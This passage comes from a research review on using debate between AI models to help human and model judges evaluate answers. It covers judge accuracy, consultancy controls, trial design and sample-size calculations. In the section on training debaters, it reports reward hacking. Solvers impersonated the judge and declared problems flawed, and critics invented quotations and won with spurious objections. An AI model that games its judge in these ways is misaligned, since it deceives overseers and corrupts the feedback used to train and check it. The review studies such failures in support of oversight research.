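Yao and colleagues recommend mixing the two types, and in one set of three-agent debates the best combination included a peacemaker and troublemakers. But the result for the mixed pair of models suggests the opposite, and the gains are small. Two copies of Qwen without any of these instructions got 83.6% right, only 0.3 points below the best of 45 combinations. With that many combinations, the best could easily be 0.3 points ahead by chance. All these pairs also did worse than Qwen alone, which got 85.5%.

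The differences in how debates ended were larger. Yao and colleagues looked at questions on which the agents initially disagreed and at least one was right. Without role instructions, pairs of Qwen copies failed to agree on the right answer in 82% of these cases. That figure includes pairs that still disagreed at the end, so it doesn't show how often a debater gave up a right answer. When a judge chose between the two final answers, it picked the wrong one in 41% of such cases. Making the judge more or less agreeable had little effect on accuracy.

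The name "troublemaker" is also misleading, because the level 1 instruction only tells a model to be accurate and honest, even if it has to disagree. Moving from level 8 to level 1 therefore makes a model less agreeable and also tells it to give more weight to accuracy. Either change could explain why pairs of peacemakers did badly.

### Which comparisons isolate the role

To isolate the effect of a role, an experiment would have to change the role and keep everything else the same. The table shows how close each comparison comes to this.

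| Comparison | What stayed the same | What changed besides the role |
|---|---|---|
| Ku and colleagues: assigned or chosen premise | Model, items and maximum number of rounds | How often debaters began in disagreement, and so how many turns they needed |
| Carro and colleagues: for or against the model's own answer | Model, questions and number of turns | Which side of the question the model defended |
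| Chen and colleagues: collaborative or competitive | Models and test items | Most of the prompt, the length of the debate and, in the main comparison, which cases the models debated |
| Prasad and Nguyen: told or not told that the chance of winning is 50% | Models, motions, sides and number of turns | Only this information, since the role was the same |
| Yao and colleagues: agreeable or independent | Models, questions and number of rounds | How much the prompt valued accuracy |

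Ku and colleagues could separate the effect of assigning sides from the effect of initial disagreement by using only items on which the two copies initially choose different premises. In half the pairs, each copy would defend its own choice, and in the other half, each would defend the other copy's choice. Both groups would then start with the same disagreement.

Carro and colleagues may already have the data for a better comparison. Where two of their models gave opposite prior answers, they could compare how well each defended the same side against the same third model. If the model that agreed with that side won more often across many questions, the side's popularity couldn't explain the difference, though the two models' general skill still could.

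The simplest test of collaboration would be to run the same prompt with and without the instruction to adopt the opponent's valid points. Researchers could then count how many sound points each group of debaters accepted, and check separately whether the instruction made the judge's verdicts more accurate.

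## Trials of complete debates before a judge

To test whether debate makes verdicts more accurate, researchers have to run complete debates on questions whose answers they know. The early trials mostly used reading comprehension. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about long texts. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could show the judge passages from a text the judge couldn't see. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) added mathematics, coding and logic tasks in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and found smaller and less consistent gains on them. As Elasky and colleagues point out, some of the earlier gains may have come from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than from the judge checking arguments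 better.

### People who read a debate or question one adviser

Two later trials recorded people's views before and after the debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One pair was about supersonic passenger flight in the United States in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government banned it, and the false one was that the government funded exploratory research and then decided the idea wasn't viable.

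Participants first said whether they thought the technology existed, and about half were wrong. They then chose between the two statements, read a debate and chose again. In the debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended an assigned statement for three rounds, in at most 100 words per turn. Another group of participants questioned a single consultant, also Claude Opus 4.5, which defended either the true or the false statement.

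Of the 92 people who read a debate about the statements they were judging, 38 (41.3%) chose correctly beforehand and 53 (57.6%) afterwards (p = 0.028). Of the 80 who questioned a consultant, 41 chose correctly beforehand and 39 afterwards.

On its own, this is weak evidence that debate beats consultancy. The debate group started ten points lower than the consultancy group and finished nine points higher, but with groups this small, a nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be chance. The debate group's final accuracy was also not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

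Rahman, Issaka and colleagues made a similar comparison using 121 claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). Half of their 68 judges held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptical. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and judges could ask them questions. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies.

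The protocols differed most in which answers people changed. The percentages below are calculated from the figures in the two papers and, for COVID-19, cover only judges with mainstream views.

| Questions | Protocol | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | Debate | 35% (19 of 54) | 11% (4 of 38) |
| Science and technology | Consultancy | 41% (16 of 39) | 44% (18 of 41) |
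| COVID-19 | Debate | 43% | 13% |
| COVID-19 | Consultancy | 42% | 36% |

Debate corrected about as many wrong answers as consultancy did, but led far fewer judges to give up right ones. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, about three-quarters of judges abandoned a wrong answer when a lone consultant argued against it, and about half abandoned a right one. In a debate, an opponent replies to the misleading case, much as an advocate's reply limited the damage in the Erfurt vaccine experiments.

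The comparison therefore depends on how often the consultant is wrong, which in both trials was about half the time. The COVID-19 judges were right in 84% of sessions with a consultant who defended the truth and in 37% of sessions with one who didn't. If 70% of the consultants had defended the truth, the judges would have been right in about 70% of sessions overall, the same as with debate. An adviser that chooses its own answer might well be right 70% of the time.

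Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Consultancy lowered it by 7.5 points among mainstream judges but raised it by 5 among sceptics. Final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy in the mainstream group, but only 4.7 points higher among sceptics, where the difference was not significant (p = 0.2). The difference between the two groups was not significant either (p = 0.13), so it would be premature to conclude that debate helps sceptics less. Each judge also assessed several claims, so the 448 sessions provide less evidence than sessions with 448 different judges would.

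In the experiments on science and technology, accuracy rose most among people who had started with the wrong general belief, from 20.0% to 44.4%. Among the others, it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. The first group had more room to improve, though, and neither rise was significant on its own.

Both protocols made people more confident. Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after consultancy, although accuracy had not improved, and from 58 to 68 after debate. Confidence was still a useful guide to accuracy after debate, when 74% of people who rated theirs 75 or higher were right, compared with 61% of everyone.

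Carro and colleagues also tested whether several people judge better than one. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took each group's majority answer. This answer was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Most of the gain came from the debate rather than the voting, since individuals in the three experiments that supplied the votes were already right about 59% of the time after the debate.

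Discussing the debate didn't measurably improve accuracy. In groups of two to four people, 63.0% were right after reading the debate and 62.2% after talking it over, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among people who discussed the debate with two language models, one assigned to each side, the share who were right rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Language models as judges

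The same debates had mixed effects on language models. GPT-5.2 chose the true statement 84.8% of the time before the debate and 90.4% after it (p = 0.044). Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 (p = 0.068) and from 72.3% to 47.5% for the small model Gemma-3-4B. GPT-4o and two Gemini models showed no significant change. Consultancy, tested only with Claude Sonnet 4, lowered its accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%.

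Most of these models could probably have answered correctly without a debate, so a debate could help them little, and the argument for the wrong answer could mislead them. The human judges had started below 50%. The contrast in the paper's title therefore partly reflects how well each kind of judge could answer before the debate.

The researchers instructed half of the model judges to hold the false general belief so that they would start out wrong. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy went from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one, though both changes could be due to chance. Consultancy narrowed the gap between the two groups, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% with the true belief and raising it from 11% to 21% with the false one. Debate did help Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with the false belief, whose accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. But the prompt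 told models both to hold the belief and to revise it if they met strong reasons, so a model that barely changed its view may have been following the first instruction more than weighing the arguments.

Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o judges were more accurate when given personas based on the demographic details and beliefs of the study's human participants. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after debates in which the debaters also knew those details, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona.

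Panels of models did best when their members differed. After discussing the debate, seven-judge panels drawn from several models improved in accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, these figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the variety of models may not explain their improvement. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no significant difference, and requiring three copies to reach a consensus reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

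### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues looked for a condition that predicts when a model judge will benefit. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. One model acted as both proposer and critic, and a weaker model, which could see the whole problem, judged whether the solution was correct.

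They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for identifying correct solutions and another for identifying incorrect ones. This measure penalises a judge that always gives the same verdict. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is 70% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 41%.

The table compares debate with open consultancy, which leaves out the critic. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict, according to a review of transcripts.

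| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (n.s.) | 82% | 31% |
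| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (n.s.) | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt, consultancy worked better, so the first gain shrank to 7.3 points. In the three pairs that gained, the share of wrong solutions the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions it rejected hardly changed. On the coding problems, adding a second consultant didn't close the gap, so the benefit there didn't come just from using more computing power.

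Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was better at classifying solutions than a judge that saw only the problem and the solution. In these pairs, judges given the critic's arguments scored within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1, so they improved by about as much as the critic's lead. In the two pairs that didn't gain, the critic had almost no lead or was slightly worse than the judge. Every debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that ability alone was not enough to make debate help.

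A judge that copied the critic would also match its score, so the match doesn't show that the judges checked anything. The transcript reviews are better evidence that they did. But in the last two pairs, the judges checked less when a critic was present, and the critic had nothing useful to add. Because these problems occurred together and there were only five pairs, the trial can't show whether debate needs a better critic, a judge that checks, or both.

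Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three pairs that gained, verdicts after the full debate matched those after the opening statements in 94 to 99% of cases. For a one-off verdict on problems like these, rebuttals therefore seem to lengthen the debate without improving accuracy.

### Training debaters to win

The debaters in these trials followed instructions but didn't learn from winning or losing. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues studied debaters that do in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model answers questions, another model (the judge) scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more common. If the judge makes systematic mistakes, the first model can learn to exploit them, which is called reward hacking.

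The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. In the baseline, the judge read a solution and decided whether its final answer was right. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, and the judge read the critic's objections before deciding. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, the solver scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy.

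The baseline solver soon learned to hack the judge by declaring problems flawed, using authoritative language and inserting comments that impersonated the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions included such impersonation. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed much more reliable and accuracy remained near its peak.

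Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with debate (74.7%) than without it (72.6%). Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result. Keeping accuracy near the peak matters more than raising the peak, because developers who lack the true answers can't tell when to stop training. Some of the delay in hacking could come from slower learning, since debate training used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and only about half of each batch trained the solver.

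Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, the critic learned to invent quotations and falsely claim that the solver had misread the problem. Giving the solver a rebuttal made the verdicts more reliable and the solver more accurate, whereas a rebuttal made no difference with the stronger judge. Rebuttals may matter more when the judge can't check the critic's claims itself.

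Training to win also made the critic less willing to agree that a solution was right. It often agreed early in training but rarely did late in training, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws. A critic prompted to make the strongest case against every solution ended up behaving the same way. Both pointed out steps that the solver had really skipped, but also quibbled over the wording of the problem. An instruction to concede sound points, like the one in Chen and colleagues' collaborative prompt, may therefore have little effect after training that rewards only refutation.

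The critic improved only slowly when the team rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether for or against the solution. It did learn to classify solutions accurately when it acted as the judge itself, so the hard part was convincing the judge.

The critic could also hack the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its messages grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably hack the judge unless the rules restrict them. In similar experiments by Wells and colleagues (2026), solvers became more accurate while critics learned to win with spurious objections.

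### Whether judges follow the argument

Most of these trials score the final verdict and don't record which claims the debaters answered, so they seldom show why a protocol worked. The transcript reviews by Elasky and colleagues are a partial exception. Rahman and colleagues also had language models label the persuasion strategies in each session. Debaters presented conflicting evidence in about two-thirds of cases, and consultants did so in 43 to 56%. The labels don't show whether a reply answered the claim it was aimed at or affected the judge.

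Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, tested more directly whether models can follow the structure of an argument. They took debates that people had mapped as graphs showing which arguments attack or support which, removed the links, and presented the arguments as a numbered dialogue. They asked models to rank the arguments by strength, then compared each ranking with scores from QuAD, a formal method that uses the links but not the wording.

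In QuAD's standard form, an attack multiplies an argument's score by one minus the attacker's score. In this test every argument started at 0.5. The three arguments from the end of the kettle debate would score as follows:

| Argument | Attacked by | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: the guarantee covers faults, not returns | Nothing | 0.5 |
| B: under the guarantee, the days count from delivery | A | 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 |
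| C: the return is late | B | 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375 |

Dung's rules accept both A and C. QuAD ranks C below A, because an attack still lowers C's score even after A has weakened that attack.

QuAD also counts support. Suppose argument D, that 2024 is a leap year, supports C. D has a score of 0.5, so its support raises C's starting score of 0.5 halfway to 1, which gives 0.75. QuAD averages this with the 0.375 that C gets from the attack, so C ends up with 0.5625, the highest score of the four. Yet C is false, because the shop counts from delivery. Agreement with QuAD therefore shows that a model has followed the structure of the debate, but it doesn't show that the model's conclusions are true.

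Sanayei and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. With n arguments and d as the difference between an argument's two ranks, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

QuAD ranks the first three kettle arguments A, C, B. A judge that understood none of them and put the latest first would rank them A, B, C and score 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

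The debates came from DebatePedia, an online collection of arguments for and against proposals, and from the jury-room play *Twelve Angry Men*. The table shows average correlations for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B.

| Debate | Number of arguments | Plain instruction | Three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DebatePedia | 13 on average | 0.11 | 0.46 |
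| *Twelve Angry Men*, Act 1 | 39 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, Act 2 | 33 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, Act 3 | 11 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

Models did worse on the longer debates and relied on the order of the conversation. Shuffling the arguments without changing the links between them lowered Llama 3 70B's correlation with the worked examples from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play.

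Argument length also mattered. With the plain instruction, the correlation on DebatePedia averaged 0.42 for the shortest quarter of arguments and 0.11 for the second-longest. The worked examples removed most of this difference. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and larger Llama models did better than smaller ones, so current models may follow structure more closely.

de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, included a question that the verdict trials leave out, namely whether a debater had addressed the counterarguments. Five professional annotators and four language models scored 51 debates. Most were between a person and a model, and the rest were between two models. The annotators rated the reasons and arguments in each debate, including how well each side had dealt with counterarguments, and then chose a winner.

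In most of the debates, GPT-4 Turbo followed a formal dialogue model with rules for asserting, questioning, challenging and withdrawing claims. Under the original rules, it sometimes challenged every statement its opponent made, so the researchers had to limit its questions and add rules about when to concede.

As judges, the models often disagreed with the annotators. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the best result on any question was about 0.6, and Phi-3.5 scored 0 on whether debaters had addressed the counterarguments. The models almost never called a debate a draw, while the annotators did so for 24% of debates.

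The models' verdicts didn't follow closely from their own ratings either. On average, they chose the side whose arguments they had scored higher in only 55% of debates, compared with 73% for the annotators. The annotators agreed closely with one another about how good the arguments were (0.86) but much less about who had won (0.41), so a verdict alone is a poor guide to which arguments a judge accepted.

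## Designing a debate to evaluate an AI system

A debate's verdict depends on the answer under discussion, the debaters and the judge. To learn about one of these, an evaluator has to keep the others as constant as possible, so the design depends on which one the evaluator wants to study.

| Purpose | What varies | What the evaluator has to know already |
|---|---|---|
| Check an answer | The answer | How often the same debaters and judge get similar questions right |
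| Measure a debater | The debater | Which answer is right, and how well the judge can tell |
| Measure a judge | The judge | Which answer is right, or how people rate the same arguments |

### Benchmarks for debaters and judges

Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, evaluated models by having them debate 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. One model defended the official answer. The other, told in its prompt that this answer was wrong, had to propose and defend an alternative. The judge, GPT-4o, didn't know the official answer. Each of the eleven models debated every other model in both roles on every question, for a total of 1,000 debates per model.

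DeepSeek V3 won 759 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 718, although Claude had answered more questions correctly on its own (80% against 74%). The rankings by wins and by solo accuracy were very similar (Spearman correlation 0.89). Most models moved only one or two places between them, and because a single question is worth two percentage points, such small shifts are weak evidence of a separate debating skill.

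Counting total wins also gives a model the same credit for defending a right answer as for talking the judge out of one. An evaluator may want to score these abilities separately, because the second could be a warning sign in a test of whether the model is safe to rely on.

The method resists memorisation. Training Llama 3.1 8B on the test questions raised its accuracy from 50% to 82% but made it worse at debating them. Every defender receives the official answer, so a model gains little by memorising it. The training may also have weakened the model's ability to argue, and the result comes from only one small model.

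*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera et al., 2025) tested judges instead, by having 23 models rate 631 opening speeches that 15 people each had already scored from 1 to 5. The stronger models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores. Qwen-72B gave speeches by the old model GPT-2 an average of about 1.5, almost two points below the human average. A judge like this could choose sensibly between two speeches but still fail most speeches if the evaluator set a pass mark of 3. The benchmark also presents each speech alone, so a model can do well on it without being able to detect when a reply fails to address the argument it is meant to answer.

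Checking an answer is harder because nobody knows whether it is right. The evaluator first has to run the same kind of debate on questions with known answers, and then assume that the new question resembles them.

### Claims, sides and order

A judge can rule on a whole answer, a message or a single claim, and single claims are usually best. A judge who rules on a whole answer may reject it because of one bad reason, and in Qian's debates, giving each message one label hid refutations of individual reasons. But Lavee and colleagues found that people often disagree about which claims a speech contains, so debaters should number their claims. This recommendation is based on these measurement problems, not on a trial that compared verdicts with and without numbering.

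Each claim may also need its own debate. Carro and colleagues had some people read a debate about one statement and then judge a different statement about the same technology. Accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%. Chance could easily explain that difference (p = 1.0), although they say the benefit carried over to the second statement.

When a debate is used to check an AI system's answer, that system should defend the answer, and a critic should be free to agree or disagree. Elasky and colleagues used this arrangement and found that the critic helped in three of their five pairs of models. Assigning the critic the opposing side guarantees an opposing case but makes its disagreement uninformative. Ku and colleagues got much lower accuracy with assigned sides, but their scoring makes that result weak evidence against assigning them.

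Assigned sides are better for evaluating debaters, because a model that chooses its own side could raise its score by picking the easier one. Each model should then defend both sides of every question. The evaluator must also check that debaters stay on their sides. Carro and colleagues worried that models trained to be truthful would end up arguing the same position in different words, so they told each debater to keep to one consistent account of the whole subject.

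Debaters can take turns or write at the same time. Liu and colleagues had people read AI-written debates about who was guilty in detective stories, and 63% chose correctly when the true side spoke first, compared with 41% when it spoke second. But the true side always spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, so the difference could come from the stories. In the earlier debates about moral dilemmas by Carro, Mester and colleagues, the second speaker had the advantage.

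The order of the arguments seems to matter, but the direction of its effect isn't predictable. The safest design is to have debaters write at the same time and to show each debate in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did in their later trial. Debaters who write at the same time can reply only to claims from earlier rounds, so claims in the last round go unanswered unless the rules add a final round for replies, with no new claims.

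### A claim record

The rules can let debaters choose which claims to answer, require them to accept or contest every claim, or require them to argue against every claim. The rules also have to define what it means when a debater leaves a claim unanswered.

Suppose a museum asks an AI system whether it can lend a painting this winter, and the system says yes. The answer is right only if four independent claims are all true. A critic grants one, contests one and ignores two. In earlier debates with known answers, 95% of the claims this critic granted were true, as were 50% of those it contested. Before anyone responds, a claim of this kind has a 70% chance of being true.

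| Claim | Critic's response | Probability if silence counts as acceptance | Probability if silence leaves the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurance covers the journey | Grants it | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The borrower's climate control works | Contests it | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The painting is sound enough to travel | Ignores it | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| No other museum has booked the painting | Ignores it | 0.95 | 0.70 |
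| All four | | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The bottom row is the product of the four probabilities. The critic said the same things in both columns, but counting silence as acceptance nearly doubles the probability that the answer is right.

Suppose the critic has to accept or contest the two claims it ignored. The answer's figure is then 0.43 if the critic accepts both, 0.23 if it accepts one, and 0.12 if it contests both. The rates above fit a prior of 0.7 only if the critic accepts four claims in nine, so these results would occur in about 20%, 49% and 31% of cases. Their average is still 0.23. A forced reply helps the evaluator distinguish stronger answers from weaker ones, without making answers look better or worse on average.

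This works only if the critic is allowed to agree with claims. If the critic had to argue against every quoted claim, as Prasad and Nguyen required, it would contest true and false claims alike. Contested claims would then be true 70% of the time, and the judge would learn nothing from the reply unless the judge could assess the argument itself.

If debaters may stay silent, the evaluator can treat silence as a third response and count how often ignored claims were true in the earlier debates. The rate would be high for a critic that skips claims it can't fault, but might be close to the prior for one that runs out of time. The two ignored claims may also not be independent. If both come from the same out-of-date catalogue entry, they may be true or false together, and the answer's probability would then be 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.33.

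Experiments give little help in choosing between these rules, because neither Prasad and Nguyen nor the Erfurt vaccine researchers isolated the effect of a duty to reply. The main argument for requiring debaters to accept or contest claims is that it produces a more informative record.

### What the judge sees and when the debate stops

A judge can read the transcript alone, or see each claim next to its reply, with the sources at hand. Rogers and Norton greatly improved recall by keeping the question on screen, which favours the second option, though they didn't test verdicts. Access to sources lets the judge check claims, but it also removes much of the advantage that debaters had in the reading-comprehension trials.

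Evaluators should usually hide who wrote each argument, so that the author's reputation can't influence the judge. This costs almost nothing.

Style is harder to hide. Liu and colleagues altered one side of each debate by making it longer, adding jargon or fallacies, or repeating an early framing. Only 30% of the people who read an altered debate could identify the biased side. These readers chose that side less often than other readers did (48% against 63%), so warnings might help. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias after the verdict, and people may have been more willing to see bias in the side they had rejected.

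Debates can stop after a fixed number of turns, when the debaters agree, or when the judge has heard enough. For problems the judge can check, fairly good evidence supports stopping early, because nearly all of the benefit in the trial by Elasky and colleagues came from the critic's first message. But rebuttals helped the weakened judge in the training experiments by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, so an evaluator should test debate length with the judge they plan to use.

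Cao and Zhao required at least two rounds and let the judge ask for more, up to five. If the judge still hadn't picked a winner by the end, the defender of the official answer won. This default is reasonable when the official answer is known to be right. But if the answer is unverified, the default would reward the system defending it for keeping the judge undecided, so it would be better to record the result as "unresolved".

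### How many verdicts a comparison needs

A small trial can easily miss an effect large enough to matter. Evaluators often plan for 80% power, meaning that the trial would detect a real effect of the expected size 80% of the time, and 5% two-sided significance, meaning that it would report an effect in 5% of cases if there were none. To compare two groups in which shares p₁ and p₂ choose the same side, the number of verdicts needed in each group is about

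n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Suppose judges choose side A 50% of the time, and an evaluator expects that adding jargon to A's argument would raise this to 58%. Comparing the altered debate with the original gives

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2436) / 0.08² ≈ 605

The evaluator could add the jargon to side A for one group and to side B for the other. If it works equally well on both sides, 58% of the first group and 42% of the second choose A. The difference is now 16 points:

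n = 7.84 × (0.2436 + 0.2436) / 0.16² ≈ 150

The trial then needs about 300 verdicts instead of 1,210. It also separates the effect of jargon from any preference for one side.

Liu and colleagues used this design, with about 160 planned verdicts for each altered side, which was enough to detect an overall shift of 8.6 points. Each of the four techniques had only about 40 verdicts per side, which gives roughly a 30% chance of detecting an 8-point shift. None of the four was significant alone, which is unsurprising with so few verdicts and doesn't suggest that any of them is harmless. The overall shift may be larger than a typical debate would produce, because Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the altered side and none away from it.

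The formula also assumes independent verdicts. If each judge gives m verdicts with a correlation of r between them, the total has to rise by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With five verdicts per judge and r = 0.1, the required total rises from 150 to 210. The same problem arises when many people judge the same few questions. A study with hundreds of readers but only four detective stories can't show that its result would hold for other stories, let alone for scientific claims.

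### Controls

Comparing a debate with simpler procedures shows which part of it is useful.

| Comparison | What it leaves out | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only judging | All arguments | Whether debate helps the judge |
| Open consultancy | The critic | What a critic adds |
| Double consultancy | Replies between two opposing advisers | What replying adds |
| Reflection control | Other models' messages | What peers add to reconsidering |

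A separate group can do the answer-only judging, or the same judges can do it before the debate. Carro and colleagues used the same judges, which let them count corrected and abandoned answers. However, judges may stick to an answer they have already given. Using a separate group avoids this but requires more people.

Consultancy needs a model as strong as the debaters. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which judges agreed more with stronger consultants and so became less accurate. Even when the models are equally strong, judge accuracy can be misleading if consultants choose their own answers, because a judge who believes everything will score well without providing any oversight if most models already tell the truth.

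*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes measuring how much more an agent gains by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. In the COVID-19 trial by Rahman and colleagues, truthful consultants persuaded the judge in 84% of sessions and untruthful ones in 63%, a difference of 21 percentage points. In the debates, the true side won 70% of the time and the false side 30%, a difference of 40 points. By this measure, the advantage of arguing for the truth was almost twice as large in debate as in consultancy.

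*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a reflection control can matter in peer debate. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions, and where they disagreed, each copy answered again under three conditions. Copies changed their answers 37% of the time when they only reconsidered their own answers (the reflection control), 47% when they saw the other copies' answers, and 51% when they also saw the other copies' reasoning. Without the control, all 51% might have been attributed to debate.

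The majority answer was right 77.35% of the time after reflection and exactly as often after full debate, but debate used 57% more tokens (the units of text that models process). The test used a single round with copies of one model, so the result doesn't rule out gains from longer or more varied debates.

The control has to use the same instruction as the debate. In a separate test by Hao and colleagues, the model changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

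Evaluators should also record which questions the debaters and the judge get wrong before the debate. Suppose a proposer and a critic are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of questions, but if they always err on the same questions, both are wrong on 20%. Among the copies in Hao and colleagues' study that started with a wrong answer and kept it after reflecting, 49% had no correct peer to learn from. Even one correct peer may not be enough. When the researchers constructed the answers of four peers, accuracy was 5.6% if none of the peers was correct, 14% if one was and 61% if two were.

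### Measuring the exchange

A useful debate record has separate entries for each debater's private answer before the debate, its response to each claim, its private answer after each turn, and the judge's verdict. Researchers can calculate other measures from these entries.

Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, developed four measures of how agents influence one another. The simplest is engagement, the average change in an agent's stance per round, weighted by how well it justifies the change:

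Engagement = Σ q · |change in stance| / (A(T − 1))

There are A agents and T rounds, and the sum covers every agent and every round after the first. Stances run from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A model judge gives each message a reasoning score, q, between 0 and 1.

In the kettle debate, measured engagement depends on whether the stances come from a private record or the public transcript. If Karl's private stance moves from −2 to 2 over two rounds, with q = 0.8, and Rosa's stays at 2, engagement is 0.8 × 4 / 2 = 1.6. Calculated from the transcript, it is 0 because Karl's public stance never changes. Neither figure reflects Rosa's concession about the leap year, because her stance on the answer stays the same.

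Responsiveness measures whether agents move towards the rest of the group. Influence asymmetry is 0 if all agents influence the others equally and 1 if a single agent has all the influence. Balance is low when the group converges suddenly or keeps swinging between agreement and disagreement. For example, if the spread of stances falls from 2 to 1.5, 1 and 0.5, each round accounts for a third of the convergence, and balance is 0.67. If the spread falls from 2 to 0.5 in a single round and stays there, balance is 0.

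To test the measures, Pitre and colleagues told agents to misbehave in specific ways. When agents ignored one another, responsiveness fell by 79% and engagement by only 21%. When one agent dominated, the score for evenly shared influence fell by 83%. Each measure fell most when agents showed the problem it was meant to detect. But responsiveness fell by only 31% when agents agreed without evidence, so it isn't a reliable test for sycophancy.

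The researchers also asked people which of two debates showed better deliberation. The average of the four measures matched their choices 70 to 75% of the time, compared with 56 to 63% for a model judge. This comparison favours the new measures because the researchers told people to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, which are close to what the measures calculate.

On 100 MMLU-Pro questions, the average score correlated at 0.52 to 0.57 with whether the final answer was right. When the initial majority was wrong, debates with high scores recovered the right answer in 74% of cases and those with low scores in 40%. Part of this relationship comes from how engagement is measured, because on multiple-choice questions it counts changed answers, and a wrong majority usually has to change its answer before the group can recover.

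None of the four measures shows whether a reply addressed a particular claim, though scores for individual replies come closer. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) describes an entry to a debate task that scores each response for quantity, quality, manner and relation (relevance). The entry produces all four scores in a single model call, so a fluent reply might get a high relevance score just because it reads well. *The Confident Liar* (2026) combines a model judge's scores for intermediate arguments with the probabilities the debating model gave to its own words. An evaluator should check such scores against people's labels of which claims each reply answered.

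### What a safety case would need

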